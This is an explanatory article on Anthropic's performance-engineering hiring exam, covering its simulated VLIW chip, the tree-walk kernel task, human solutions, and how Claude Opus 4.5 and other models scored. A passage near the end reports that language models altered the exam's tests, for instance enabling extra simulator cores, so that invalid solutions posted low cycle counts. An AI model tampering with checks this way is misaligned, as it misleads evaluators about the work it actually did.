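# Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's Performance Engineering Hiring Exam

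## What did Anthropic announce, and what is the exam for?

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. That day, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" on a take-home exam the company uses to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster or more cheaply on given hardware. Applicants take the exam unobserved on their own computers. Anthropic reported that the model achieved its score within the prescribed two hours, and added in a footnote that it had let the model make several attempts and had selected among them.

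This claim is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic's New Model Outperforms Human Engineers* implies a comparison with engineers in general, but Anthropic compared the model only with people who had applied for one kind of job and taken one exam, not with its own staff. Anthropic also said that the exam doesn't test skills such as collaboration and communication. Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, told VentureBeat that the result was perhaps a sign of how useful models would become at work, though he acknowledged that they were further ahead in engineering than in other fields.

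Candidates get a working program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to run faster. The score is the number of clock cycles, which The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* explains as the computational steps the chip needs to complete the task. "Higher" therefore means a better score, which on this exam is a lower number. Before Opus 4.5, Anthropic was also using the exam as an internal benchmark for new models.

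### What performance engineers do

AI companies run their models on accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic the models use. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, and a chip that does little else can be much faster than a general-purpose processor. Google's first such chip, the TPU, ran neural networks at 29 times the throughput of an ordinary CPU. Anthropic uses GPUs, which were originally graphics chips, as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

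A kernel is a small program that does one computation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Two kernels can produce identical results at very different speeds, because speed depends largely on how often the program waits for data from memory and how many of the chip's arithmetic units it keeps busy. In *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks for testing whether language models can write kernels, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues say that writing good ones is slow and takes a lot of expertise. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes this work as a concrete bottleneck in AI development.

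Kernels are only part of the job. The sample projects in Anthropic's *Performance Engineer* job posting include writing kernels that let a model run on less precise numbers, which take up less memory. They also include writing software that spreads requests across machines, building a distributed system that keeps working when parts of it fail, and finding the cause of network delays. Anthropic also expects its TPU kernel engineers to tell researchers how changing a model would affect its speed. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, ML Acceleration* posting describes the common aim as getting the most out of the company's computing resources, both in training models and in inference, which means running finished models for users.

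Small gains in speed are worth a great deal here. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains a good example. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, found a way to make one important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (Together the two figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.)

A 1% saving on computing and infrastructure would have been worth over $170 million to Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. The company's expenses for that period were $34.5 billion, and more than half went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The saving would pay about 200 engineers for a year at $850,000 each, the top base salary in the performance engineering posting. This is a rough illustration, since no single kernel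 affects the whole bill. Still, there is room for savings in both research and serving customers. Of an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Faster code also matters when chips are scarce, because a company that gets more work out of the chips it already has needs to buy less computing capacity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed the loss mainly on capacity it had bought under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year deals.

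### How the exam came about

In November 2023 Anthropic was much smaller, but its spending on chips had started to climb as it prepared to train and launch Claude 3 Opus. It had secured new clusters of TPUs and GPUs, and a large Trainium cluster was on its way, but it did not have enough performance engineers to use them all. Tristan Hume, who leads a performance optimization team at Anthropic and previously built tools for analysing program speed at the trading firm Jane Street, posted on Twitter asking people to get in touch. More promising candidates replied than the company could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing the exam to pick out the strongest, as he describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

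Take-home tests have a bad reputation among engineers, and Hume thinks they mostly deserve it because their problems tend to be generic, which makes them boring and poor at telling candidates apart. Hume meant the new test to resemble the job. A live interview at Anthropic lasts about 50 minutes, and few engineers ever face a coding deadline that short. Hume initially gave candidates four hours, enough to read an unfamiliar system properly and perhaps build a tool for debugging it. Candidates work unobserved in their own editor.

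Hume also wanted luck to affect the score as little as possible. If a problem depends on one clever insight, a good engineer who happens to miss it scores the same as a bad one. The exam therefore offers many separate improvements to find, and enough depth that even strong candidates don't have time to try all their ideas. This spreads the scores widely, which helps rank the strongest candidates.

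Another goal was that candidates should need no specialist knowledge. This conflicted a little with the goal of resembling the job, which requires a lot of it. Hume therefore made the imaginary chip behave much like a TPU but gave it a task that didn't involve deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Most performance engineers had not worked on deep learning at that point, and Hume thought good ones could learn the specifics after they joined. The last goal was that the exam should be fun. Many candidates seem to have enjoyed it, since they kept working past the four hours.

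Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it explicitly allowed AI on this one. Brandom (2026), in *Anthropic has to keep revising its technical interview test*, presented the later changes to the exam as an effort to stay ahead of cheating with AI, overlooking the fact that candidates were allowed to use it. Hume reasoned that engineers use AI tools at work, and that a model could not completely solve a problem several hours long, so candidates would still have to show their own skills. That assumption held for a little over a year. Because AI was allowed, not all the human scores on the exam are from people working alone.

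### Did the exam pick good engineers?

Hume says that it did. His first example is an early candidate, from the batch that answered the Twitter post, who scored far above everyone else and started at Anthropic in early February 2024. He began optimizing kernels immediately, and he also found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. A compiler translates code into a chip's instructions. When this one worked out where an item sat in a large array of numbers, the result could be too big to fit in 32 bits.

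More than 1,000 candidates have completed the exam since then, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. They make up most of the performance engineering team and include people who got the Trainium cluster running and worked on every model release since Claude 3 Opus. Several of the best performers came straight from an undergraduate degree.

That last detail is probably the most persuasive. A recent graduate's résumé gives little evidence that they can do a job like this, so Anthropic was relying heavily on the exam in those cases, and the hires did well. Otherwise the evidence is fairly thin. It comes from the person who designed the test and consists of a few cases and a general judgement, with no figures on how closely scores tracked later performance. Anthropic also sees only the work of people it hires, so it cannot easily tell how many good engineers it rejected because of a poor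 score. A very high score from a person seems to have meant something, but it is harder to know how much an average score meant.

### The versions of the exam

Opus 4.5 did not take the same exam as that first candidate. Hume revised it as successive Claude models caught up with the applicants, and Anthropic later published a further variant. In order:

- **Early 2024:** Anthropic starts using the four-hour version.
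- **By May 2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet has become good enough that more than half of candidates would do better to hand the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model edits and runs code. Hume then tries a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beats almost everything that people had produced in four hours.
- **Later in 2025:** Hume introduces the two-hour version. Its starting point is roughly where Opus 4 began to struggle, and the simulated chip has some new features. The shorter limit has a mundane explanation: candidates had trouble finding four free hours, and this was delaying hiring by weeks.
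- **November 2025:** Anthropic announces that Opus 4.5 has outscored all human candidates on the two-hour version. Hume had tested a pre-release copy in Claude Code and then in an internal harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its attempts and keeps it working. Anthropic subsequently moves its applicants to a replacement test built from unusual programming puzzles.
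- **January 2026:** Anthropic publishes the exam for anyone to try, with no time limit. Hume's account of its history appears on 21 January.

The two-hour version was in use for only several months, so most of the 1,000 or so candidates probably took the four-hour one.

The public version is a hybrid of earlier versions, although Anthropic (2026) calls it the "original" take-home in the notes that accompany the code. It has the chip from the two-hour version, with the extra instructions and better debugging tools, but goes back to the slowest starting code. Candidates on the two-hour version began with a program that took 18,532 cycles. The published program is 7.97 times slower, at roughly 148,000 cycles. Because the chip is the same, the cycle counts of finished solutions to the two versions are comparable, even though people working on the public version start from slower code and have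 no time limit.

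## What does the exam ask a candidate to do?

Candidates start with a short Python file that generates a slow program for the simulated chip, instruction by instruction. They edit the Python so that it generates a faster program with the same results. The score depends only on how many cycles the program takes on the simulated chip, not on how long the Python takes to run. The task's size is fixed and only its random numbers change, so candidates can tailor the program to that size.

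### The simulated chip

The chip has five kinds of unit, which all work at the same time:

| Unit | Operations per cycle | What one operation does |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar arithmetic | 12 | Adds, multiplies, shifts or compares two numbers |
| Vector arithmetic | 6 | Does the same to eight pairs of numbers |
| Load | 2 | Copies one number, or eight neighbouring numbers, from main memory |
| Store | 2 | Copies one number, or eight neighbouring numbers, back to main memory |
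| Flow | 1 | Chooses between two values, or jumps to another part of the program |

The vector units use SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), so one instruction adds eight pairs of numbers in the time a scalar instruction adds one pair. In a tour of the machine, trirpi, an engineer who works on AI kernels, calculates that the chip can do 60 pieces of arithmetic in a cycle, with six vector operations covering 48 numbers and the scalar units handling another 12.

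VLIW stands for "very long instruction word". In an ordinary processor, the hardware determines which instructions can run at the same time as it runs the program. On a VLIW chip, the programmer or the compiler decides this in advance and writes the operations for each cycle as one bundle. A bundle on this chip has room for 23 operations, so a bundle with only one leaves 22 slots idle for that cycle.

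Some operations can't share a bundle. All the units read their inputs at the start of a cycle and write their results at the end, so an operation that needs another one's result has to wait for the next cycle. A typical step in the exam adds a constant to a number, shifts the same number's binary digits to the left, then combines the two results. Baidya explains in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1* that the first two operations can run together but the third can't, so the step takes at least two cycles however many units are free. Candidates can avoid wasting those cycles by giving the idle units work on other inputs.

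The data starts in main memory, which the arithmetic units cannot access, so the program first has to copy numbers into a small, fast scratch memory that holds only 1,536 of them. An ordinary CPU manages its fast memory largely by itself, but on accelerators the programmer often has to manage it, which is one reason Hume built the chip this way. Candidates also get a viewer that shows every instruction in every cycle, similar to the tools Anthropic's engineers use on Trainium, so they can see where units are idle.

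In the four-hour version, the chip had several cores, and the warm-up was to spread the work across them. Hume dropped the warm-up from the two-hour version because Claude had already solved it and because it slowed candidates down without revealing much about them.

### The tree walk

The program has to move 256 numbers, the inputs, down a binary tree. The tree has 11 levels, numbered 0 to 10. There is one node at the top, the root, and each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, so the bottom level has 1,024 and the whole tree 2,047. Each node holds a random number. All the inputs start at the root and take 16 steps, or rounds. For each input in each round, the program does the following:

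1. It fetches the number at the input's current node.
2. It combines that number with the input's value using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.
3. It scrambles the result with a hash function, which has six stages.
4. It moves the input to the left-hand node below if the hash is even, and to the right-hand one if it is odd. From the bottom level, the input returns to the root.

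Suppose an input has the value 5 and the root holds 8. In binary these are 0101 and 1000, which differ in three places, so XOR gives 1101, or 13. To this 13, the first stage of the hash adds a constant, 2,127,912,214, and 13 shifted left by 12 binary places, which is 13 × 4,096 = 53,248. The total is 2,127,965,475. Five more stages follow, with different constants and shifts and with XOR in place of some additions. The chip keeps only the last 32 binary digits of each result. The final hash is 2,316,045,320, which is even, so the input goes left. The nodes below node *i* are 2*i* + 1 and 2*i* + 2, so the input moves from the root, node 0, to node 1 and begins the next round there with 2,316,045,320 as its value.

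The program can't predict that left turn without finishing the hash, so the 16 rounds for each input have to run in order. The 256 inputs are independent of each other, however, and almost all the possible speedup comes from working on many of them at once. Hume based the task on the classic machine learning problem of running many examples through a decision tree without any branching in the code. Only a few candidates had seen that problem before.

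### Where the cycles go

The starting program in the public version takes 147,734 cycles. It processes 256 inputs over 16 rounds, which makes 4,096 node visits, so each visit takes about 36 cycles. Half of those cycles are spent on the hash, which has six stages of three operations each. The program is slow because it handles one input at a time and puts one operation in each bundle. Candidates on the two-hour version started with a program that took 18,532 cycles, or about 4.5 per visit, so it was already doing a good deal of work in parallel.

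The first improvements from the slow starting point are large, as *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) records for one solution. Using vector instructions, which process the 256 inputs as 32 groups of eight, brought the count to 25,165. Packing several operations into each bundle brought it to 15,438. The program still took each group through all 16 rounds before starting the next group, so neighbouring instructions mostly depended on each other. Completing each round for every group before starting the next round reduced the count to 5,870.

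After that, loading becomes the bottleneck. A vector load copies eight neighbouring numbers, but eight inputs at different parts of the tree need numbers from eight different places. Fetching these together is called a gather. The chip has no gather instruction, so the program must use eight separate loads. At two loads per cycle, that takes four cycles for each group in each round. The whole task requires 4,096 of these loads, which take at least 2,048 cycles.

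According to Hume, most people conclude at this point that they have reached the limit of the memory and can't go much further. This is reasonable, because the calculation is correct for any program that loads every node.

The arithmetic would allow a much lower score. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), which documents another solution, puts the arithmetic at 16 operations per visit: one XOR with the node's number, 12 operations for the hash, and three to find the next node. The hash takes 12 operations instead of 18 because three of its stages compute (*a* + *c*) + (*a* shifted left by *s* places), which equals *a* × (1 + 2^*s*) + *c*. In the example above, the first stage is 13 × 4,097 plus the constant. The vector units can multiply and add in a single operation, so each of these three stages takes one operation instead of three.

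The total is 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 operations, which take about 1,092 cycles at 60 per cycle. This assumes that every arithmetic slot is full in every cycle and that no visit can be done in fewer than 16 operations. Loading every node takes 2,048 cycles, so a program that does this leaves nearly half of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

### Getting past the memory limit

A program can't copy the whole tree into scratch memory at the start, because the tree has more nodes than scratch memory has places. Even a smaller tree would be of little use there, because each arithmetic instruction has its scratch addresses written into it in advance. Only an instruction that reads or writes main memory can use an address that the program has just calculated, such as the address of the node an input has reached.

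Near the top of the tree, many inputs share a node, so the program can use fewer loads. In the first round all 256 inputs are at the root, and one load can serve them all. In the second round each input is at one of two nodes, in the third at one of four, and in the fourth at one of eight. The program can load these nodes' values once, keep them in scratch memory, and use the flow unit's selection instruction to pick the right one for each input. The vector form of that instruction takes two lists of eight values and eight yes-or-no conditions, and chooses one value from each pair.

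At level 2, for example, the four possible nodes are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an input's last two turns determine which one it has reached. If an input went right and then left, the first selection uses the latest turn, left, to choose node 3 over node 4. The second uses the same turn to choose 5 over 6. The third uses the earlier turn, right, to choose between those two results and gives 5, the node the input has reached. In general, a level needs one fewer selection than it has nodes, and each selection handles a full group of eight inputs.

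Because the tree has 11 levels and the walk has 16 rounds, the inputs pass through levels 0 to 10 once and then through levels 0 to 4 again. If the program uses selection on levels 0 to 3, it avoids loading in eight of the 16 rounds, which leaves 2,048 loads, or 1,024 cycles. Each group needs 0, 1, 3 and 7 selections on the four levels, or 11 per pass. For 32 groups and two passes, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* counts 704 selections. The flow unit can do one per cycle, so they take 704 cycles, but they run alongside the loads and the arithmetic, and all three now fit into roughly 1,100 cycles.

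Treating level 4 the same way would be a mistake, because selections would then limit the program's speed instead of loads. Level 4 has 16 nodes and needs 15 selections per group, or 960 for both passes. Loading would fall to 768 cycles, but the flow unit would need 1,664.

A candidate can make progress on the loading problem by finding only part of the trick. Loading the root only once is a fairly natural idea, and it saved 247 cycles in the solution described below. Finding the whole trick still helps a lot, so the problem can look like the one-insight puzzles Hume wanted to avoid. Hume says that the two-hour version put more weight on such insights than on debugging or writing a lot of code.

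With half of the loads gone, arithmetic becomes the tightest limit, so the program has to do less of it to run faster. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a way to combine two stages of the hash. The third stage turns a number *x* into 33*x* + *c*. The fourth adds another constant, *d*, to that result, separately shifts the result left by nine places, and takes the XOR of the two. The program can skip the intermediate result and calculate both inputs to the XOR directly from *x*, as 33*x* + (*c* + *d*) and 16,896*x* + 512*c*. Each takes a single multiply-add, so with the XOR the two stages need three operations instead of four. A visit then takes 15 operations, and the minimum for the arithmetic falls from 1,092 cycles to 1,024.

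This solution, which finished in 1,158 cycles, also saves work in the last stage of the hash. That stage includes an XOR with a constant, and the next round starts with an XOR with the node's number. If that number is already in scratch memory, the program can XOR the constant into it beforehand and skip one operation in each visit. The constant is odd, so leaving it out of the hash makes even hashes odd and odd ones even, and the program has to swap left and right to compensate. The figure of 1,092 cycles is therefore a useful estimate for one way of doing the calculation, but it isn't a minimum. A public leaderboard described in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* includes a run of 999 cycles by a later Claude model.

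### Why packing is hard

These totals show only that the work *could* fit. The programmer still has to assign every operation to a specific cycle, and the totals have to balance within each stretch of the program as well as overall.

In *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, Peter Cawley describes the task as placing all of a program's operations in a grid, using as few rows as possible while keeping the operations in a valid order. Cawley is a long-term contributor to LuaJIT, a compiler for the programming language Lua, and spent some years at a high-frequency trading firm, according to *Peter Cawley* (2024), a speaker profile from the open-source conference FOSDEM. Each row of the grid represents one cycle and has two cells for loads, two for stores, one for flow, and seven and a half for vector arithmetic. One and a half of the arithmetic cells come from the 12 scalar units, which together can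 do that much vector work.

A programmer can choose which cells an operation takes up. To find a node on level 3, a group can load the numbers, which takes eight load cells and one arithmetic cell, or select them, which takes seven flow cells. Arithmetic can also replace a selection. If *t* is 1 or 0, then *b* + *t* × (*a* − *b*) gives *a* or *b*. This takes one multiply-add when *a* and *b* are known in advance, because the program can compute their difference once at the start, but two operations when they are the results of earlier selections, because it has to subtract each time. Doing all of level 3 this way takes ten arithmetic cells.

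The best option for a group depends on which cells are empty at that moment, which depends on the choices made for all the other groups. A mix of instructions that matches the ratio of 7½ to 2 to 1 over the whole program can still give a poor result, because every cycle needs to be close to that ratio. So choosing the instructions and scheduling them become one problem with a vast number of possible answers. Cawley considers this the real substance of the challenge. The best programs use selection for more than 280 of the 512 gathers. Levels 0 to 3 account for only 256, so these programs treat some groups on level 4 differently from others.

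Filling the slots isn't enough either. The solution in *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* ended with its load units busy 100% of the time and its vector units 95%, but it still took 1,524 cycles. A better schedule could hardly have helped unless the program also did fewer loads. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) contains the working notes of an AI-run search that cut a program for this exam from 1,897 cycles to 1,140. The notes list changing only the scheduler's priorities among the things not to try again.

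The 1,524-cycle program has around 11,000 operations, and a small change to one part of the calculation can shift thousands of them, so scheduling them by hand would be tedious. Most strong solutions therefore include a small compiler. The programmer describes the calculation, and the compiler assigns each operation to a cycle. To try a different mix of instructions, the programmer just runs the compiler again. Hume reports that among people who ignored the original exam's time limit, the best submissions included complete compilers of this kind.

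### From 2,107 cycles to 1,218

The solution in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* is a good one to follow because its compiler is simple and the write-up gives a cycle count for each change. The solver wrote the program with labels instead of scratch addresses, for example "the value of group 7 in round 3 after the second stage of the hash". Every instruction wrote its result under a new label. The compiler recorded which instructions needed which results, then went through the program cycle by cycle, filling each bundle with instructions that were ready until it ran out of slots. It also assigned the scratch addresses, reusing each one as soon as no later instruction needed its value.

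| Change | Cycles |
|---|---|
| First compiled version, which loads every node | 2,107 |
| Load the root only once | 1,860 |
| Use selection on level 1 | 1,722 |
| Use selection on level 2 | 1,655 |
| Use selection on level 3 | 1,620 (but too big for scratch memory) |
| Give the compiler the instructions one group at a time | 1,548 |
| Load fewer constants and start the arithmetic earlier | 1,498 |
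| Use the scalar units for vector work | 1,240 |
| Rearrange the last four groups | 1,218 |

The first version took just over the 2,048 cycles that the loads require, so the compiler was working well. The gains then shrank with each level, although every level removed the same number of loads. By level 3 the loads needed only 1,024 cycles, but the program took 1,620. The compiler was moving all the groups down the tree roughly together. While they were all near the top there was nothing to load, so the load units were idle for about 300 cycles. The level 3 selections also happened at the same time, and their intermediate results needed at least 1,900 places in scratch memory, which has only 1,536.

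Changing the order of the instructions solved both problems. The solver had been listing the first round for all groups, then the second round, and so on. It now listed all 16 rounds for the first group, then all 16 for the second. This spread the groups out, so that some were loading numbers deep in the tree while others were selecting near the top. The write-up calls this a fairly lucky coincidence. The opposite change had cut the earlier solution from 15,438 cycles to 5,870. That program's simple packer took instructions strictly in the order it received them, so it needed independent ones next to each other. The compiler here could pick any instruction that was ready, so the order mainly affected which groups got ahead.

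The biggest gain came from using the scalar units, which had been mostly idle. Eight of the 12 can do one vector instruction together, with each unit handling one of the eight numbers. The other four can do half of another instruction and leave the second half for the next cycle. This doesn't work for multiply-add, which only the vector units have. The chip could now do seven and a half vector instructions per cycle instead of six, and the count fell by 258.

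The last change dealt with the end of the program, where only a few groups were still running and there was too little independent work to fill the bundles. The solver listed the final four groups round by round again, which saved 22 cycles. The result of 1,218 cycles is about 12% above the estimate of 1,092, and the solver thought further work on the compiler would bring diminishing returns.

None of this requires much background knowledge. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026) describes how someone who had never optimized a kernel and didn't know what SIMD or VLIW meant got to 2,333 cycles. That fits Hume's aim of testing general ability over specialist knowledge, although this person had no time limit and a lot of help from language models.

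### What the exam leaves out

Real chips are messier than this one. Cawley lists several well-known problems in compiler work that the exam avoids:

- **Control flow:** The chip has jump instructions, but a good solution doesn't need them. It can run in a straight line from beginning to end, with the same instructions whatever the data.
- **Delays:** Every instruction finishes within one cycle, including loads from main memory. On real hardware a load can take hundreds of cycles, and much of the programmer's effort goes into finding other work for the chip to do in the meantime.
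- **Conflicts in memory:** Compilers normally have to be careful about moving a load past a store, in case both use the same address. Here the program reads the tree from one region of memory and writes its results to another, so the problem hardly comes up.
- **Caches:** The speed of a load never depends on what the program loaded before.

The lack of caches probably matters least, since managing memory by hand is a normal part of programming accelerators. The one-cycle loads seem a bigger simplification. The chip also has no matrix multiplication unit, and it has only one core, so programs don't need to move data between processors. Some of these gaps follow from Hume's decision to keep deep learning out of the exam.

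However, the basic design is less exotic than it may seem, because, as Cawley points out, AI uses more VLIW hardware than many people realise. Cawley considers the exam "an OK proxy" for experience as a compiler engineer, but much prefers it as a challenge with unlimited time to a two-hour test.

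## How did Opus 4.5 reach its score?

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on the two-hour version of the exam in two ways. Hume watched the model work in Claude Code and gave it a hint, and that session roughly tied the best human score. Anthropic also used an internal harness that had the model make several attempts and selected among them, and this beat the best human score.

### The session in Claude Code

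In Hume's session, the model gradually improved its program over two hours. It removed the first bottlenecks and then made all the common micro-optimizations, small local changes that each save a few cycles. It reached Anthropic's passing score for candidates in under an hour.

Then it stopped. It had concluded, as most people do, that the limit on loading from memory made further progress impossible. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible. It thought for a while and found the trick to get past the limit. It spent the rest of the session debugging, tuning and adding further optimizations, and at the two-hour mark its score matched the best that any person had achieved in that time.

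So the model passed the exam without help, but it had help when it tied the best candidate.

### How much did the hint help?

According to Hume, the hint was only a number, not a method. Hume hasn't published the number, but it was presumably well below 2,048, the minimum for a program that loads every node. A lower score is possible only if some of those loads are unnecessary. With the hint, the model only had to find a way past the limit, not work out whether one existed.

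The hint probably helped mostly by keeping the model from stopping early. About half of the two hours remained, and the model found the trick by itself once it resumed work, so it evidently had the ability. Without the hint, it would apparently have submitted what it had. Telling real limits from apparent ones is a large part of performance engineering, and the model mistook an apparent limit for a real one until Hume corrected it.

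Some informal experiments on the public version also suggest that a target helps, though not reliably. They come from *Anthropic's original take home assignment open sourced* (2026), a Hacker News thread started by myahio. One participant, languid-photic, gave 12 coding agents the same instructions and one try each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the best result, 2,124 cycles, while Opus 4.5 reached 4,973 in about an hour. Four agents, including a version of GPT-5.2 Codex on its highest reasoning setting, made no improvement. Another participant, lawrencechen, gave that same Codex model little more than an instruction to beat 1,487 cycles, and it reached 1,606 in 53 minutes. A third participant got 1,526 from it with the same prompt, but Opus 4.5, apparently also given that prompt, stopped at 3,433.

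These runs are weak evidence, because each is a single run in a different set-up and the public code includes Anthropic's list of scores, so even the agents without an explicit target could have seen which scores were possible. But they show that giving Opus 4.5 a target isn't always enough to get it past the memory limit.

Anthropic hasn't said whether candidates on the two-hour version knew what score was possible. If they didn't, the model in Hume's session had useful information they lacked.

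### The six published scores

When Anthropic released the exam in January 2026, it listed six results, all for models that started from the two-hour version's code.

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session in Claude Code |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
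| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Anthropic says the 1,790 score approximately matches the best human performance in two hours. Hume describes the end of the Claude Code session the same way, so the score probably came from that session, in which case Opus 4.5 had a hint. The score behind the November announcement is probably 1,579, about 12% lower than 1,790, since it's the only score from two hours in the harness.

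The load limit helps explain the gaps between these scores. This is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't published the programs, and it assumes that the models saved loads as people did, by sharing them near the top of the tree. Sharing the loads on one of the top levels removes about 512 loads, or 256 cycles. A program also needs 16 cycles to load the 256 inputs. The minimum is 2,064 cycles for a program that shares no loads, 1,808 if it shares them at the root, 1,552 if it shares them at the root and level 1, and 1,296 if it shares them at the root and levels 1 and 2.

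Opus 4's score of 2,164 is what one would expect from a tightly packed program that still loads every node. Opus 4.5's 1,790 is slightly too low for a program that shares only the root, so the model must have avoided at least some of the loads on level 1. A score of 1,579 is barely possible with sharing on only the root and level 1, and would require almost perfect packing. The three lowest scores require some sharing on level 2 or below.

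Other models have also stalled just above 2,048 cycles. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro describes an automated loop in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly modified earlier programs. It reached 2,160 cycles after 15 rounds, which took about half an hour, but another 30 rounds over two more hours barely improved on that. GPT-5.2 reached 2,124 and Opus 4 reached 2,164, so three models from three companies ended up within 120 cycles of the limit. Getting past it seems to require a separate step that more time doesn't necessarily bring.

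Extra time past the limit does help. Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic had released two months before Opus 4.5, beat Opus 4.5's two-hour score by 31 cycles after running for much longer. Opus 4.5 cut its own score by 92 cycles in another nine and a half hours. The harness matters too. After the launch, Anthropic improved it in what Hume calls a generic way, presumably meaning that the changes weren't specific to this exam, and the same model cut a further 124 cycles to reach 1,363. Some of that improvement may come from a longer run, because Anthropic doesn't give an exact time for that score.

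### Why several attempts help on this exam

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using more of it. With serial test-time compute, the model reasons for longer, and each step builds on the ones before. With parallel test-time compute, the model makes several independent attempts, and a selection procedure picks one without being given the correct answer. Anthropic used parallel test-time compute for the November exam result.

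Choosing among the attempts is usually the hard part. If a question has one short answer, the simplest method is a majority vote. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) does this and argues that several independent lines of reasoning make better use of a fixed budget than one long one. Another method is to train a scoring model to judge which attempt is best. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Claude scored 84.8% with the equivalent of 256 attempts per question.

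Anthropic combined tests with a scoring model when it evaluated Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to the model's launch notes, Anthropic generated several fixes for each problem, discarded any that broke the visible tests, and used the scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%. The scoring model could still choose a wrong fix over a right one because it had no access to the benchmark's final tests.

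On the exam, the harness can run every program on the simulator, check that the results are correct and read off the number of cycles. This gives an exact ranking, so the harness doesn't need a vote or a scoring model. A majority vote would be useless anyway, since two attempts will rarely produce the same program and the most common one needn't be the fastest.

This makes extra attempts unusually valuable. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) finds that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grows steadily each time the number of attempts is multiplied by a constant, a pattern that holds over four orders of magnitude. On many tasks a model can't fully benefit from this because nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) notes that when repeated attempts help,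 better verification could improve a model's results. On the exam, verification is already close to perfect.

It is not quite perfect, because a model can tamper with the test. Anthropic reports that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day after the public release was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. For example, a model might add support for several cores, see no speedup, find that the simulator is set to one core, and change the setting as if it were a bug. A harness that selected on cycle count alone would select this program over a valid one.

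There's no sign that this happened in Anthropic's own runs. One participant in the Hacker News thread suspected that the model had loaded the answers into memory, and another replied that the score would then have been unbelievably low. That's a good reply, because storing 256 known results takes 16 cycles, plus a little more to load them. The reply doesn't rule out a subtler cheat, such as using the extra cores, but Anthropic knows about that one and could easily check for it.

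### How much can selection add?

Suppose that the scores of individual attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one attempt is no more than *x* standard deviations better than average. The probability that all *n* independent attempts are within that limit is Φ(*x*)^*n*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best attempt, and its average is

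E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of *x*. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for the expected value at any rank, from the best to the worst. For 16 attempts it comes to about 1.77, so the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical attempt.

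The table below applies this to an invented case, in which single attempts average 1,800 cycles with a standard deviation of 100. Anthropic hasn't published either figure for Opus 4.5.

| Attempts | Standard deviations better than average | Expected best score (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,744 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1,697 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1,658 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1,623 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1,593 |

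In this example, making 16 attempts instead of one saves 177 cycles, and making another 16 saves only 30 more. The first few attempts help a lot because a single attempt needs some luck to do as well, and only about 4% would reach 1,623 cycles or better.

The real scores probably form two clusters rather than a bell curve, because some attempts will get past the memory limit and others won't. One cluster would be just above 2,048 and the other well below it. The result then depends on whether at least one attempt finds a way past the limit. If each attempt has a probability *p* of finding it, the probability that at least one of *n* does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 10%, a single attempt would usually fail, but at least one of 16 would succeed 81% of the time.

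This suggests how the harness could have managed without a hint. One session had stopped too early and needed Hume's number to get further. With enough attempts, a harness could succeed even if most of them stopped too early, as long as one carried on.

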